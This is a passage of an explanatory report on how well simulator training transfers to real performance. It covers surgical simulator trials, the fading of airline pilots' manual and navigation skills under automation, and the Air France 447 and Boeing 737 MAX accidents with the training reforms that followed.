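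Gu, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Reality-Integrated Flight Training Compared to Traditional Methods*. At an American university, 421 students on a course with virtual reality needed an average of 99.6 flight hours to qualify as private pilots, while 159 students on the previous course had needed 116. About 65% of each group passed the flight test at the first attempt. The new course scheduled only about eight hours of virtual reality. If virtual reality alone had saved the 16 flight hours, its transfer ratio would be about 2, higher than for the first three hours in Illinois. Other changes probably contributed. The new students had 27 more hours of one-to-one or small-group teaching on the ground, and the earlier ones trained during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have interrupted their lessons.

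### From the simulator to the gallbladder

The best-known surgical experiment also tested people on the real task. In 2002, Neal Seymour and colleagues at Yale randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to standard training with or without practice on a keyhole-surgery simulator called MIST VR. The simulator group practised until they matched scores set by experienced surgeons. Each resident then separated a patient's gallbladder from the liver, supervised by a surgeon who did not know which group the resident was in. Two other surgeons, who also did not know the residents' groups, watched videos of the operations and checked every minute for eight kinds of error.

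Residents who had trained on the simulator made an average of 1.19 errors per operation, compared with 7.38 for those who had not. The residents without simulator training were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn non-target tissue. The simulator group also worked 29% faster, but *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*, a review of such trials, lists only the fall in errors as statistically significant.

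With eight residents in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than sixfold. Checking every minute also gave slower residents more chances to have an error recorded, and one of the eight types of error was a failure to make progress, so the count partly measures speed. Still, a randomised trial from 2004 in the same review also found a benefit from simulator training. Grantcharov and colleagues tested 20 trainees on real patients before and after training, and those who had used a simulator improved more in speed, errors and economy of movement.

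MIST VR showed simple shapes on a screen, which the resident had to grasp, move and touch with a virtual burning tool. It reproduced the reversed movements and lack of depth that make keyhole surgery awkward, and residents could get used to these without a realistic picture of an operation.

However, simulator practice can make trainees faster without improving their surgical technique. *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency*, a 2025 review, describes a German trial in which medical students practised on box trainers and a virtual-reality simulator. When they removed a pig's gallbladder, they were about a quarter faster than untrained students and made fewer movements, but raters saw no significant difference in the quality of their technique.

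Seymour's trial also helped to popularise proficiency-based training, in which trainees practise until they reach a standard instead of for a fixed time. People learn at different speeds, so ten hours may be too many for one resident and too few for another. Trials with robotic simulators have had mixed results. In a randomised trial by Valdis and colleagues (2015), which set a pass mark above 90%, heart surgery trainees who practised in virtual reality were faster and scored higher when they freed an artery from the chest wall and repaired a heart valve. But Almarzouq and colleagues (2020) compared trainees who practised until they reached a standard with trainees who practised for three days, and found no difference in their later performance in the operating room. Three days may have been enough for most of the second group to reach the standard.

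Simulator practice does not always help. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that trainees did no better at robotic hysterectomy after warming up on a simulator. That would make sense if simulators mainly teach basic movements, because trainees who already know those movements would gain little from another half-hour of practice.

### When practice teaches the wrong response

Negative transfer occurs when practice in one setting worsens performance in another. If the simulator group in the earlier example had needed 22 hours in the aircraft instead of 15, the ratio would be (20 − 22) / 10, or −0.2. A whole course seldom has a negative ratio, but a good average can hide one manoeuvre that the simulator teaches wrongly.

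The H125 study found negative or limited transfer in approaches, hovering and recovery from vortex ring state, in which a helicopter sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Sotiropoulos-Georgiopoulos and Johnson attribute this to the limits of the headset and the motion platform. A pilot who learns to recognise vortex ring state by cues that the real helicopter does not give may react too late.

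American Airlines Flight 587 is the best-known case in which investigators suspected negative transfer. In November 2001 the airliner flew into another aircraft's wake after taking off from New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The airline had trained its pilots with a simulator exercise in which a wake rolled the aircraft past 90 degrees while their control inputs briefly had no effect. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2004 that this exercise could have led the first officer to overestimate the effects of a wake and encouraged him to respond too aggressively. The board also blamed the sensitive rudder controls. Nobody can know how he would have reacted without the exercise. However, the simulator had let pilots practise large rudder movements without showing them the loads on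 the fin.

### Surprise, fear and living tissue

Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong because the sessions are for practicing failures. On an ordinary flight, a pilot may not have seen a serious failure in years, and has to notice it and believe it is real before responding. Simulator practice may therefore prepare pilots better for responding to a failure than for recognizing one. Instructors can help by varying the type and timing of failures, or by running some sessions in which nothing fails.

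A pilot in a simulator also knows that he will survive a crash. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues warn of a "simulator mind set", in which pilots are too relaxed or do things they would never do in an aircraft. A surgical resident at a simulator is in the same position, since she can tear a virtual artery and restart the exercise.

Living tissue is harder to imitate than an aircraft. Engineers can measure one airliner and use the resulting model for all others of its type, but patients differ in anatomy, and scarring or inflammation can make the same organ tough in one person and fragile in another. Tissue also stretches, tears and swells as the surgeon works on it, and a computer has to simplify these changes to respond in real time. Blood spreads over the tissue and hides its source. Dead animal tissue feels more realistic than a computer model, but it does not bleed unless someone pumps fluid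 through it.

Console surgeons can practise some of their fallback skills without realistic tissue. Ballas and colleagues (2019) used a modified training torso to rehearse the emergency removal of a robot from a patient. After three sessions, the participants carried out more of the critical actions and felt more confident. A plastic torso is enough for this because the team is learning the order of steps and who does each one. Once the robot is out of the way, the surgeon has to find and stop the bleeding by hand, which is much harder to rehearse.

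## The Boeing 747-400 simulator test of pilots' manual flying skills

Researchers can also use a simulator to find out which skills experienced pilots have lost. Bainbridge expected both hand-eye and cognitive skills to fade when automation does the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and removed the automation one system at a time. The pilots could still steer the aircraft fairly well, but many lost track of where they were on the route or failed to deal with a faulty instrument.

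The seven captains and nine first officers were volunteers from American airlines. They had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 623 of them in the past year, but had little recent practice at flying without aids. All 16 had practised this thoroughly during their early training, but only two still switched off all the aids from time to time to keep their skills sharp.

### Steering without the autopilot

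An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates how far to pitch or bank the aircraft and shows this on the pilot's display as a command to follow. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to the next leg at each waypoint.

To test hand-eye skills, Casner and colleagues kept the route programmed in the flight computer and varied the other aids. The pilots flew first with all the aids on, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then by hand using only the basic instruments and setting the power themselves. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. To save time, the team tested the autopilot only on the arrival. The simulator was Level D, the highest grade, and the airport was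 Memphis, where few of the pilots had flown. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The table shows how many assignments the pilots missed. Pilots missed an assignment if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

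| Assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: sideways guidance beam | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: vertical guidance beam | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
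| Approach: altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | – | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The pilots missed 34 of 336 assignments (10%) without the flight director and 19 of 336 with it. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were largely intact, if a little rusty. The pilots who lost a guidance beam on the approach noticed quickly and rightly broke off the landing.

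The missed approach is the exception. The speed result is reversed in the paper's text, with more errors when pilots had the flight director, but the paper's table gives the figures above. The table is more believable because pilots without the flight director also had to manage the engine power while climbing away, and they did no better on any other measure in the approach or missed approach. On the arrival, partial automation was no better than none. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off.

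They found no link between recent hand-flying practice and these errors. But only two pilots practised without any aids, so the experiment was unlikely to detect one.

### Navigating without the computer

In the navigation test, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons called VORs, without the flight management computer. To do this, a pilot tunes a beacon, sets a course towards or away from it, flies that course and then sets up the next leg from the chart. None of the 16 pilots ever practised this in normal flying.

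Fifteen of them could still tune the beacon, and 15 could fly to it. The trouble came afterwards:

- Four pilots read out a lower altitude from the chart but did not descend to it, missing five of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet.
- Four did not set the course for the final approach.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing if they could not see the runway.
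- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six did not fly the published heading when they climbed away.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. The others still remembered how to work the equipment, but they had stopped keeping track of the aircraft's position against the plan and preparing the next step, tasks the computer normally does for them.

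The test is good evidence that the pilots could not navigate reliably without the computer, but weaker evidence that they had once been able to. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group of pilots who still used beacons regularly. They inferred that the pilots had lost the skill from the pilots' reports of thorough early training. The hand-eye and navigation scores are also hard to compare, because straying 10 knots from a speed and forgetting a descent are different kinds of error. On a real flight, an alert copilot would probably have caught some of the mistakes.

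### Faults without a warning

The aircraft normally alerts the crew when an instrument system fails. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled these alerts and introduced three faults. The pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the heading indicator showed the wrong direction, and a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. For the first two faults, other instruments still gave correct readings.

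| Pilots who... | Altimeter fault | Heading fault | Airspeed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or nearly stalled | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but many didn't compare their readings with the other instruments in the cockpit. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude.

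The airspeed fault was the most dangerous. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stick shaker rattled the control column to warn of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between four and 13.

Seven pilots said their airline at least sometimes made them practise with puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the rest. The group is small, but the result fits the researchers' suspicion that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures instead of teaching pilots how to investigate an unfamiliar one. Casner similarly told Inside Science, in *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), that the pilots were aware of the problems but had a poor process for troubleshooting them.

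### Wandering minds

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether he or she was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. Pilots answered "something else" 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Taking away the navigation computer also cut these answers, from 20% to 5%.

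A companion study from the same simulator sessions found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered during quiet periods, although automation is supposed to free them to think ahead (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*).

Casner and colleagues think this explains which pilots had lost their navigation skills. Pilots still practise navigation when they follow the computer's work and check each new course against the chart, but not when they set the computer and think about something else. If so, the pilots whose minds wandered most should navigate worst, and they did. Unrelated thoughts had a correlation of 0.56 with navigation errors, accounting for about 30% of the variation in them, and a correlation of 0.76 with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed fault. They had no significant correlation with steering errors.

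The explanation is plausible, but the correlations cannot prove it. The researchers measured the pilots' thoughts and errors in the same five-hour visit and did not observe how they had supervised their computers in previous years. A tired or bored pilot might daydream and make mistakes that day without having lost any skill. Some pilots may be both less attentive and worse at navigating for reasons unrelated to automation. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. A better test would assign some pilots at random to follow the computer's work closely for several months, then test everyone without it.

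### Forgetting after a break

An earlier experiment had found the same split between the two kinds of skill. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots kept their hand-eye skills surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but became much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. That experiment measured forgetting directly, which the NASA study could not do, but its pilots did not fly at all during the break. Airline pilots watch the computer navigate on every flight, and Casner and colleagues showed that watching does not reliably maintain the skill.

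A study for the FAA, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), found that pilots can also lose skill in using the automation. It compared eight current Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 pilots with eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles with the automation available, and all made a stable approach. But those who had been away had trouble finding the right page in the flight computer and remembering how its modes interact. Some also extended the flaps and landing gear late on the approach, and two of these forgot to call for the landing checklist.

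Half of all the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, with no clear difference between the groups, so time away did not explain every difficulty. Lubold and colleagues mainly analysed what a few pilots said and did, so their study is better suited to identifying which skills may fade than to measuring how fast they fade.

### Larger losses in other studies

European researchers have found more serious weaknesses in hand flying. In the thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots just after they had passed their regular licence check. They had to fly an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then climb away because cloud hid the runway. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but weak. The main results also appeared in a 2010 paper.

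The pilots' total flying hours made no significant difference, but the number of approaches they had flown by hand in the past month mattered. The average was only three, and pilots who had flown more by hand kept a steadier speed (the correlation with speed variation was −0.44) and moved the controls differently. Ebbatson compared recent practice with dozens of measures of performance, so a few of the links he found are probably due to chance. But the result for speed is fairly strong, and it matters because poor speed control contributes to many accidents.

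*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in Germany, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and the first officers 16.6. After the autopilot and flight director failed, seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence test. The difference between those counts could be due to chance, but the captains' typical error was also more than twice as large as the first officers', and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

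The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Haslbeck and Hoermann's larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), separated the effects of rank and type of route by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul routes. The type of route predicted performance best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. The study could not fully separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft the pilots flew, but it makes age a less likely explanation.

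These results conflict less with Casner and colleagues' than the conclusions suggest, and "largely intact" was a generous description of the NASA pilots' skills. The NASA study counted a pilot as off the guidance beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale. The German limit was one dot, about half as far. Even by the more lenient standard, two or three of the 16 NASA pilots lost a beam without the flight director, which is not obviously better than seven of 27 captains exceeding the stricter one.

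The tasks and samples differed too. Ebbatson's pilots flew with a failed engine, and the German pilots flew at night, in conditions meant to resemble the end of a long flight. The NASA pilots were volunteers, who may be more confident in their skills than average, while the German airline scheduled randomly chosen pilots to take part. The European studies also had enough variation in recent practice to detect its effect. Most likely, steering skills fade without practice, but more slowly than navigation and fault-finding, and the loss becomes apparent in demanding conditions.

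The German results are encouraging about new pilots. The first officers had learned to fly about five years earlier and worked on a highly automated Airbus, yet they flew more accurately by hand than captains with over four times their experience. Frequent landings seem to maintain that skill even in an automated aircraft. They may do little to maintain the skill of navigating without a computer, which the German tests did not examine. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had done about a quarter of their flying in aircraft without a flight computer, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold for pilots with less thorough early training.

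### How fast skill fades

If researchers knew how fast skill fades, regulators could set the interval between practice sessions accordingly. To measure this, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, taught 38 beginners at Delft University of Technology to hold a simulated airliner's roll and pitch on target with a sidestick, then retested them after breaks of two to six months. The beginners lost skill quickly at first and more slowly later, and relearned it faster than they had originally learned it.

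The team used beginners because working pilots could not stop flying for six months. But each beginner trained for only two and a half hours, in 100 runs of 90 seconds, so a pilot with thousands of hours may forget much more slowly. In her thesis on the same experiment, *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) calls for a larger study with breaks of up to several years.

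Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, goes further and uses a decay formula to work out how often pilots should practise:

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

R(0) is the starting skill, R(t) is the skill left after time t without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov takes 80% of the starting skill as the minimum. If a pilot loses 30% in four months, λ is 0.089 per month and the pilot reaches the minimum after two and a half months. If the pilot loses 15% in four months, reaching the minimum takes five and a half months.

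The answer therefore depends heavily on the measured rate. Leonidov attributes the figure of 30% in four months to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each pilot only once and reported no such rate. Nobody has yet measured a rate for airline pilots that could justify a precise training interval.

### Keeping pilots in practice

Most rules on recent experience set a minimum number of flights without specifying which skills pilots must practise. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in their aircraft type in the past 90 days, which they can do without navigating by beacon. The NASA pilots flew an average of 12 hours a week, and 15 of the 16 still made navigation errors. Leonidov notes that the rules don't require hand-flying practice more often than the annual check, and that checks often include it only briefly.

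Regulators have recommended more hand flying but have not required it. The European regulator recommended it in 2013, and in 2017 the FAA advised airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot whenever it is safe and practical. PBS reported that a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. The audit also found that only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring.

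Some pilots told Ebbatson that they faced a "catch 22" because hand flying adds to their workload and the risk of straying outside limits, but avoiding it lets their skills decay. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes fading skill partly to restrictive airline policies and to pilots' fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. An airline that wants its pilots to practise should make clear that it won't punish small deviations on a hand-flown approach in good weather.

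The kind of practice also matters. Eleven of the 16 NASA pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough, because the flight director still processes the instrument readings and calculates the control inputs. For long-haul pilots, *Flying the Needles* suggests mixing long and short routes, which would give them more landings.

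Casner and colleagues worried most about pilots' weaknesses in keeping track of a route and diagnosing faults. More hand flying would do little for these, because steering the last few miles to the runway doesn't exercise either skill. They suggest practising both in flight, in regular training or on cheaper computer-based simulators.

Casner and colleagues also suggest more active monitoring, in which the pilot does some of the computer's work in parallel. For a descent from 35,000 to 5,000 feet, for instance, the pilot could apply the usual rule of three nautical miles per thousand feet, get 90 miles, and only then look at where the computer plans to start the descent. This takes almost no effort and exercises the right skill, but they doubt whether people can keep it up with a system that seldom fails.

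The evidence for hand-flying practice is better than the evidence for active monitoring, but it is still indirect. The pilots in Ebbatson's study had some choice about how often they flew by hand, and the better ones may have done it more because they enjoyed it. The German comparison is less open to this objection because a pilot's routes largely determine the number of landings. An airline could test this directly by randomly assigning pilots to extra hand flying, beacon navigation or neither for six months, and then testing all of them on both skills in a simulator.

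## Air France 447, the Boeing 737 MAX and the changes to simulator training

On 1 June 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 lost their airspeed readings at night over the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed another 346. Commentators often blame these accidents on pilots who had forgotten how to fly, which explains little about the 737 MAX crashes and only part of the Air France one, because that crew had never practised much of what they needed.

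### How Air France 447 stalled

The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders that a salvage team recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air to determine the aircraft's speed.

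When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which computers stop the pilot from raising the nose too far, to "alternate law", in which the pilot can stall the aircraft. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The air then stops following the wing's upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even if the aircraft is already falling.

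| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right seat takes over and pulls back on his sidestick while correcting a roll |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again and shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
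| About 1 min | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet and starts to fall |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The climb slowed the aircraft. An airliner flying at 240 metres per second that rises 900 metres without extra thrust slows to about 200 metres per second. Air France 447 lost more speed than that because its steep angle also increased the drag.

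The pilot could have avoided all this by keeping the nose a few degrees up and setting normal cruise power until the readings returned, which took about a minute at most. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling back on the stick. He may have been reacting to a false drop of about 300 feet on his altimeter, or concentrating on the roll. Before the autopilot disconnected, he had also wanted to climb out of the cloud.

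His colleague noticed the climb and told him to descend, but went back to looking for the fault. Neither pilot mentioned a stall. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the messages on the central screen listed the effects of the fault without naming its cause. The flight director disappeared from the display and came back with a command to climb. At one point the pilot reduced the thrust and tried to extend the air brakes, so he may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast.

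The stall warning became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

The instruments were also confusing. Just before impact the nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon, as it might in a climb. But the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at almost the same speed, so its path sloped 45 degrees downwards. Ignoring the wind, the angle of attack was about 61 degrees. The A330 did not show the pilots this angle.

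### What the crew had practised

All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the year or so before the accident. The exercise was set at low altitude, and the screen showed none of the messages that confused them over the Atlantic. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise.

The copilots had experienced stalls in their basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320. Those sessions were at low altitude, where an aircraft has a wider margin between its normal angle of attack and the stall warning than at high altitude. Pilots did not repeat them when they moved to the A330 or in their regular training. The captain had done a stall exercise at 33,000 feet, but on an older type of Airbus at a previous airline. Airbus's training manual described practice in recovering from unusual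 attitudes as unnecessary because the aircraft had protections against them, but those protections were no longer working when the crew needed this practice.

A simulator of the time could not have supplied all of this training. Its flight model reproduced the first shaking before a stall but had no data for a fully developed stall. The simulator also did not alert pilots or instructors when it left the range that engineers had checked against the aircraft. Without new technology, airlines could still have taught pilots to fly gently by hand at high altitude and to recognise an approaching stall. At the trial, according to AeroXplorer, Air France's lawyer said the airline had the means for high-altitude training but had sincerely believed it was unnecessary.

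### How MCAS moved the tail

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produced lift that made the control column feel too light. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

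The software worked as follows:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If that vane showed a high angle while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the movable tailplane to push the nose down. It could turn it by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.
3. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with electric switches on the control wheel.
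4. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

If MCAS turns the tailplane 2.5 degrees each time it activates, a pilot who reverses each movement fully can continue flying. If the pilot turns it back only 1 degree each time, the tailplane is 4.5 degrees out of place after three activations, and the control column may no longer be able to raise the nose. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted an unwanted nose-down movement of the tailplane. Boeing bypassed this cut-out for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

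On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the vane that MCAS used read about 20 degrees too high. The false reading set off a stall warning at take-off, and once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain corrected these nose-down movements more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off.

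Indonesian investigators found in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that technicians had recently installed the faulty sensor and that the same problem had affected the previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and reached Jakarta. Their log entry about the defect was incomplete, and nobody fixed the defect. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the final report listed nine contributing factors.

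After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to treat the fault as a "runaway stabiliser", meaning a tailplane that moves without a command, and to switch off its electric motor. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did this in March 2019. They then had to move the tailplane with a hand wheel beside their seats. The thrust was still at its take-off setting, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail for them to move it. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

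Simulator practice might have misled the pilots about the trim wheel. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected the software for MAX simulators, which had not reproduced the force needed to turn the wheel in some conditions. The flaw created a clear risk of negative transfer, because a pilot who had turned the wheel easily in a simulator would have had no reason to act before the speed built up.

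### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions, which cost airlines money and take crews away from flying. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the sessions. The FAA accepted a computer-based course instead and in 2016 agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who set the training requirements did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and given it more power over the tailplane.

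Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they already knew the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. But a typical runaway is continuous, while MCAS stopped and started. The faulty vane also caused a stall warning and false speed and altitude readings. An alert that the two vanes disagreed would have helped, but on most of the aircraft it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

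Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

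### Whether the pilots had lost their skill

On Air France 447, the automation stopped and the pilot had to fly by hand near the aircraft's maximum altitude, which he had hardly ever done. The MAX pilots were already flying by hand, and first had to find out what was counteracting their control inputs. More hand flying in normal conditions would have maintained their manual skills, but would not have taught them that MCAS existed.

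There is a strong case for blaming the Air France 447 crash on a lack of pilot skill. Every pilot learns in the first hours of training to lower the nose in a stall, but the pilot at the controls held it up. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying seriously from their flight path.

The copilots had never learned this skill at that altitude, so they could not have lost it. Pilots had also made the same mistake long before airliners had computers like the A330's. The BEA describes the 1974 crash of a Boeing 727 in which ice blocked the pitot probes and made the speed reading too high. The crew mistook the stall warning for the shaking that comes with excessive speed, tried to slow down and stalled.

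The BEA also found that almost all the crews who had heard a stall warning during earlier airspeed failures considered it surprising and irrelevant. None of the crews studied had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. When so many pilots don't respond as expected, improving individual pilots' skills cannot fully solve the problem. Airbus and the regulators had classified the failure partly on the assumption that crews would diagnose it quickly, much as Boeing had for MCAS.

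French courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the crash. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal (DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026)). The appeal court did not rule out pilot errors but thought the crew had not been prepared well enough for an "extremely complex failure", as Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports. Because a criminal verdict assigns legal responsibility, it does not show that the pilot's actions made no difference.

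We can test the explanations by imagining each cause removed. A pilot well practised in high-altitude flying would probably have saved Air France 447. A clear message that the airspeeds were unreliable might also have saved it, though this is less certain because both pilots realised something was wrong with the speeds. With the MAX, a second sensor to check the first would have prevented both crashes whatever the pilots' skill. The aircraft was badly designed because it needed an unusually good response to one broken sensor, even though the earlier Lion Air crew survived the fault. American investigators did criticise the official Ethiopian report for giving too little attention to the crew's handling of speed and thrust.

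### New training for stalls and upsets

Regulators responded to Air France 447 and several similar accidents with upset prevention and recovery training. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as banking very steeply or pitching the nose far too high. Pilots learn to notice an upset developing, avoid it, and recover if they can't.

European airlines had to include this training from 2016. Since December 2019, new European airline pilots have also had to do at least three hours of it in a real aeroplane, where they feel forces that no training simulator can sustain. In the United States, a 2013 rule required airlines to add full stalls, upsets and hand flying with unreliable airspeed to their simulator sessions by 2019. The Colgan Air crash of February 2009, in which the captain also responded wrongly to a stall warning, was a major reason for the American reforms.

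The stall procedure changed as well. At the time of the Air France 447 crash, the standard procedure was to lower the nose and apply full thrust together, and training led pilots to expect little loss of height. The pilot of Air France 447 did apply full thrust. Pilots now learn to reduce the angle of attack first and accept the loss of height, because thrust alone cannot end a stall.

To practise this, they need a simulator that behaves realistically after the wing has stalled. Investigators had already recommended better stall simulation after a DC-8 crashed in 1996. Under American standards issued in 2016, engineers can combine flight tests, wind-tunnel data and the judgement of pilots who know how the aircraft stalls. The simulated stall has to be representative rather than exact, because a real stall can differ from one attempt to the next.

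The model must cover at least ten degrees beyond the angle at which the wing stalls, so for a wing that stalls at 10 degrees, it must cover angles up to at least 20. Air France 447's angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, so even a modern training simulator might not reproduce the flight's last three minutes reliably. This limitation is less serious for training because a crew should recover long before reaching that angle. Instructors also now have displays that show when the simulator has left its validated range, so they can stop an exercise before pilots learn the wrong response.

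For the MAX, American, Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities met airline crews in London in September 2020 to review Boeing's proposed training (Good Morning America). Two months later the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again, on condition that its pilots first trained in a simulator. Boeing therefore lost the saving it had sought by keeping training short. The simulator sessions covered MCAS, a runaway stabiliser, the manual trim wheel and a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off.

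The redesign made a repeat much less likely. MCAS now activates only if both vanes agree, and only once in response to a false reading. According to Boeing, pilots can always override it with the control column.

### Practising the unexpected

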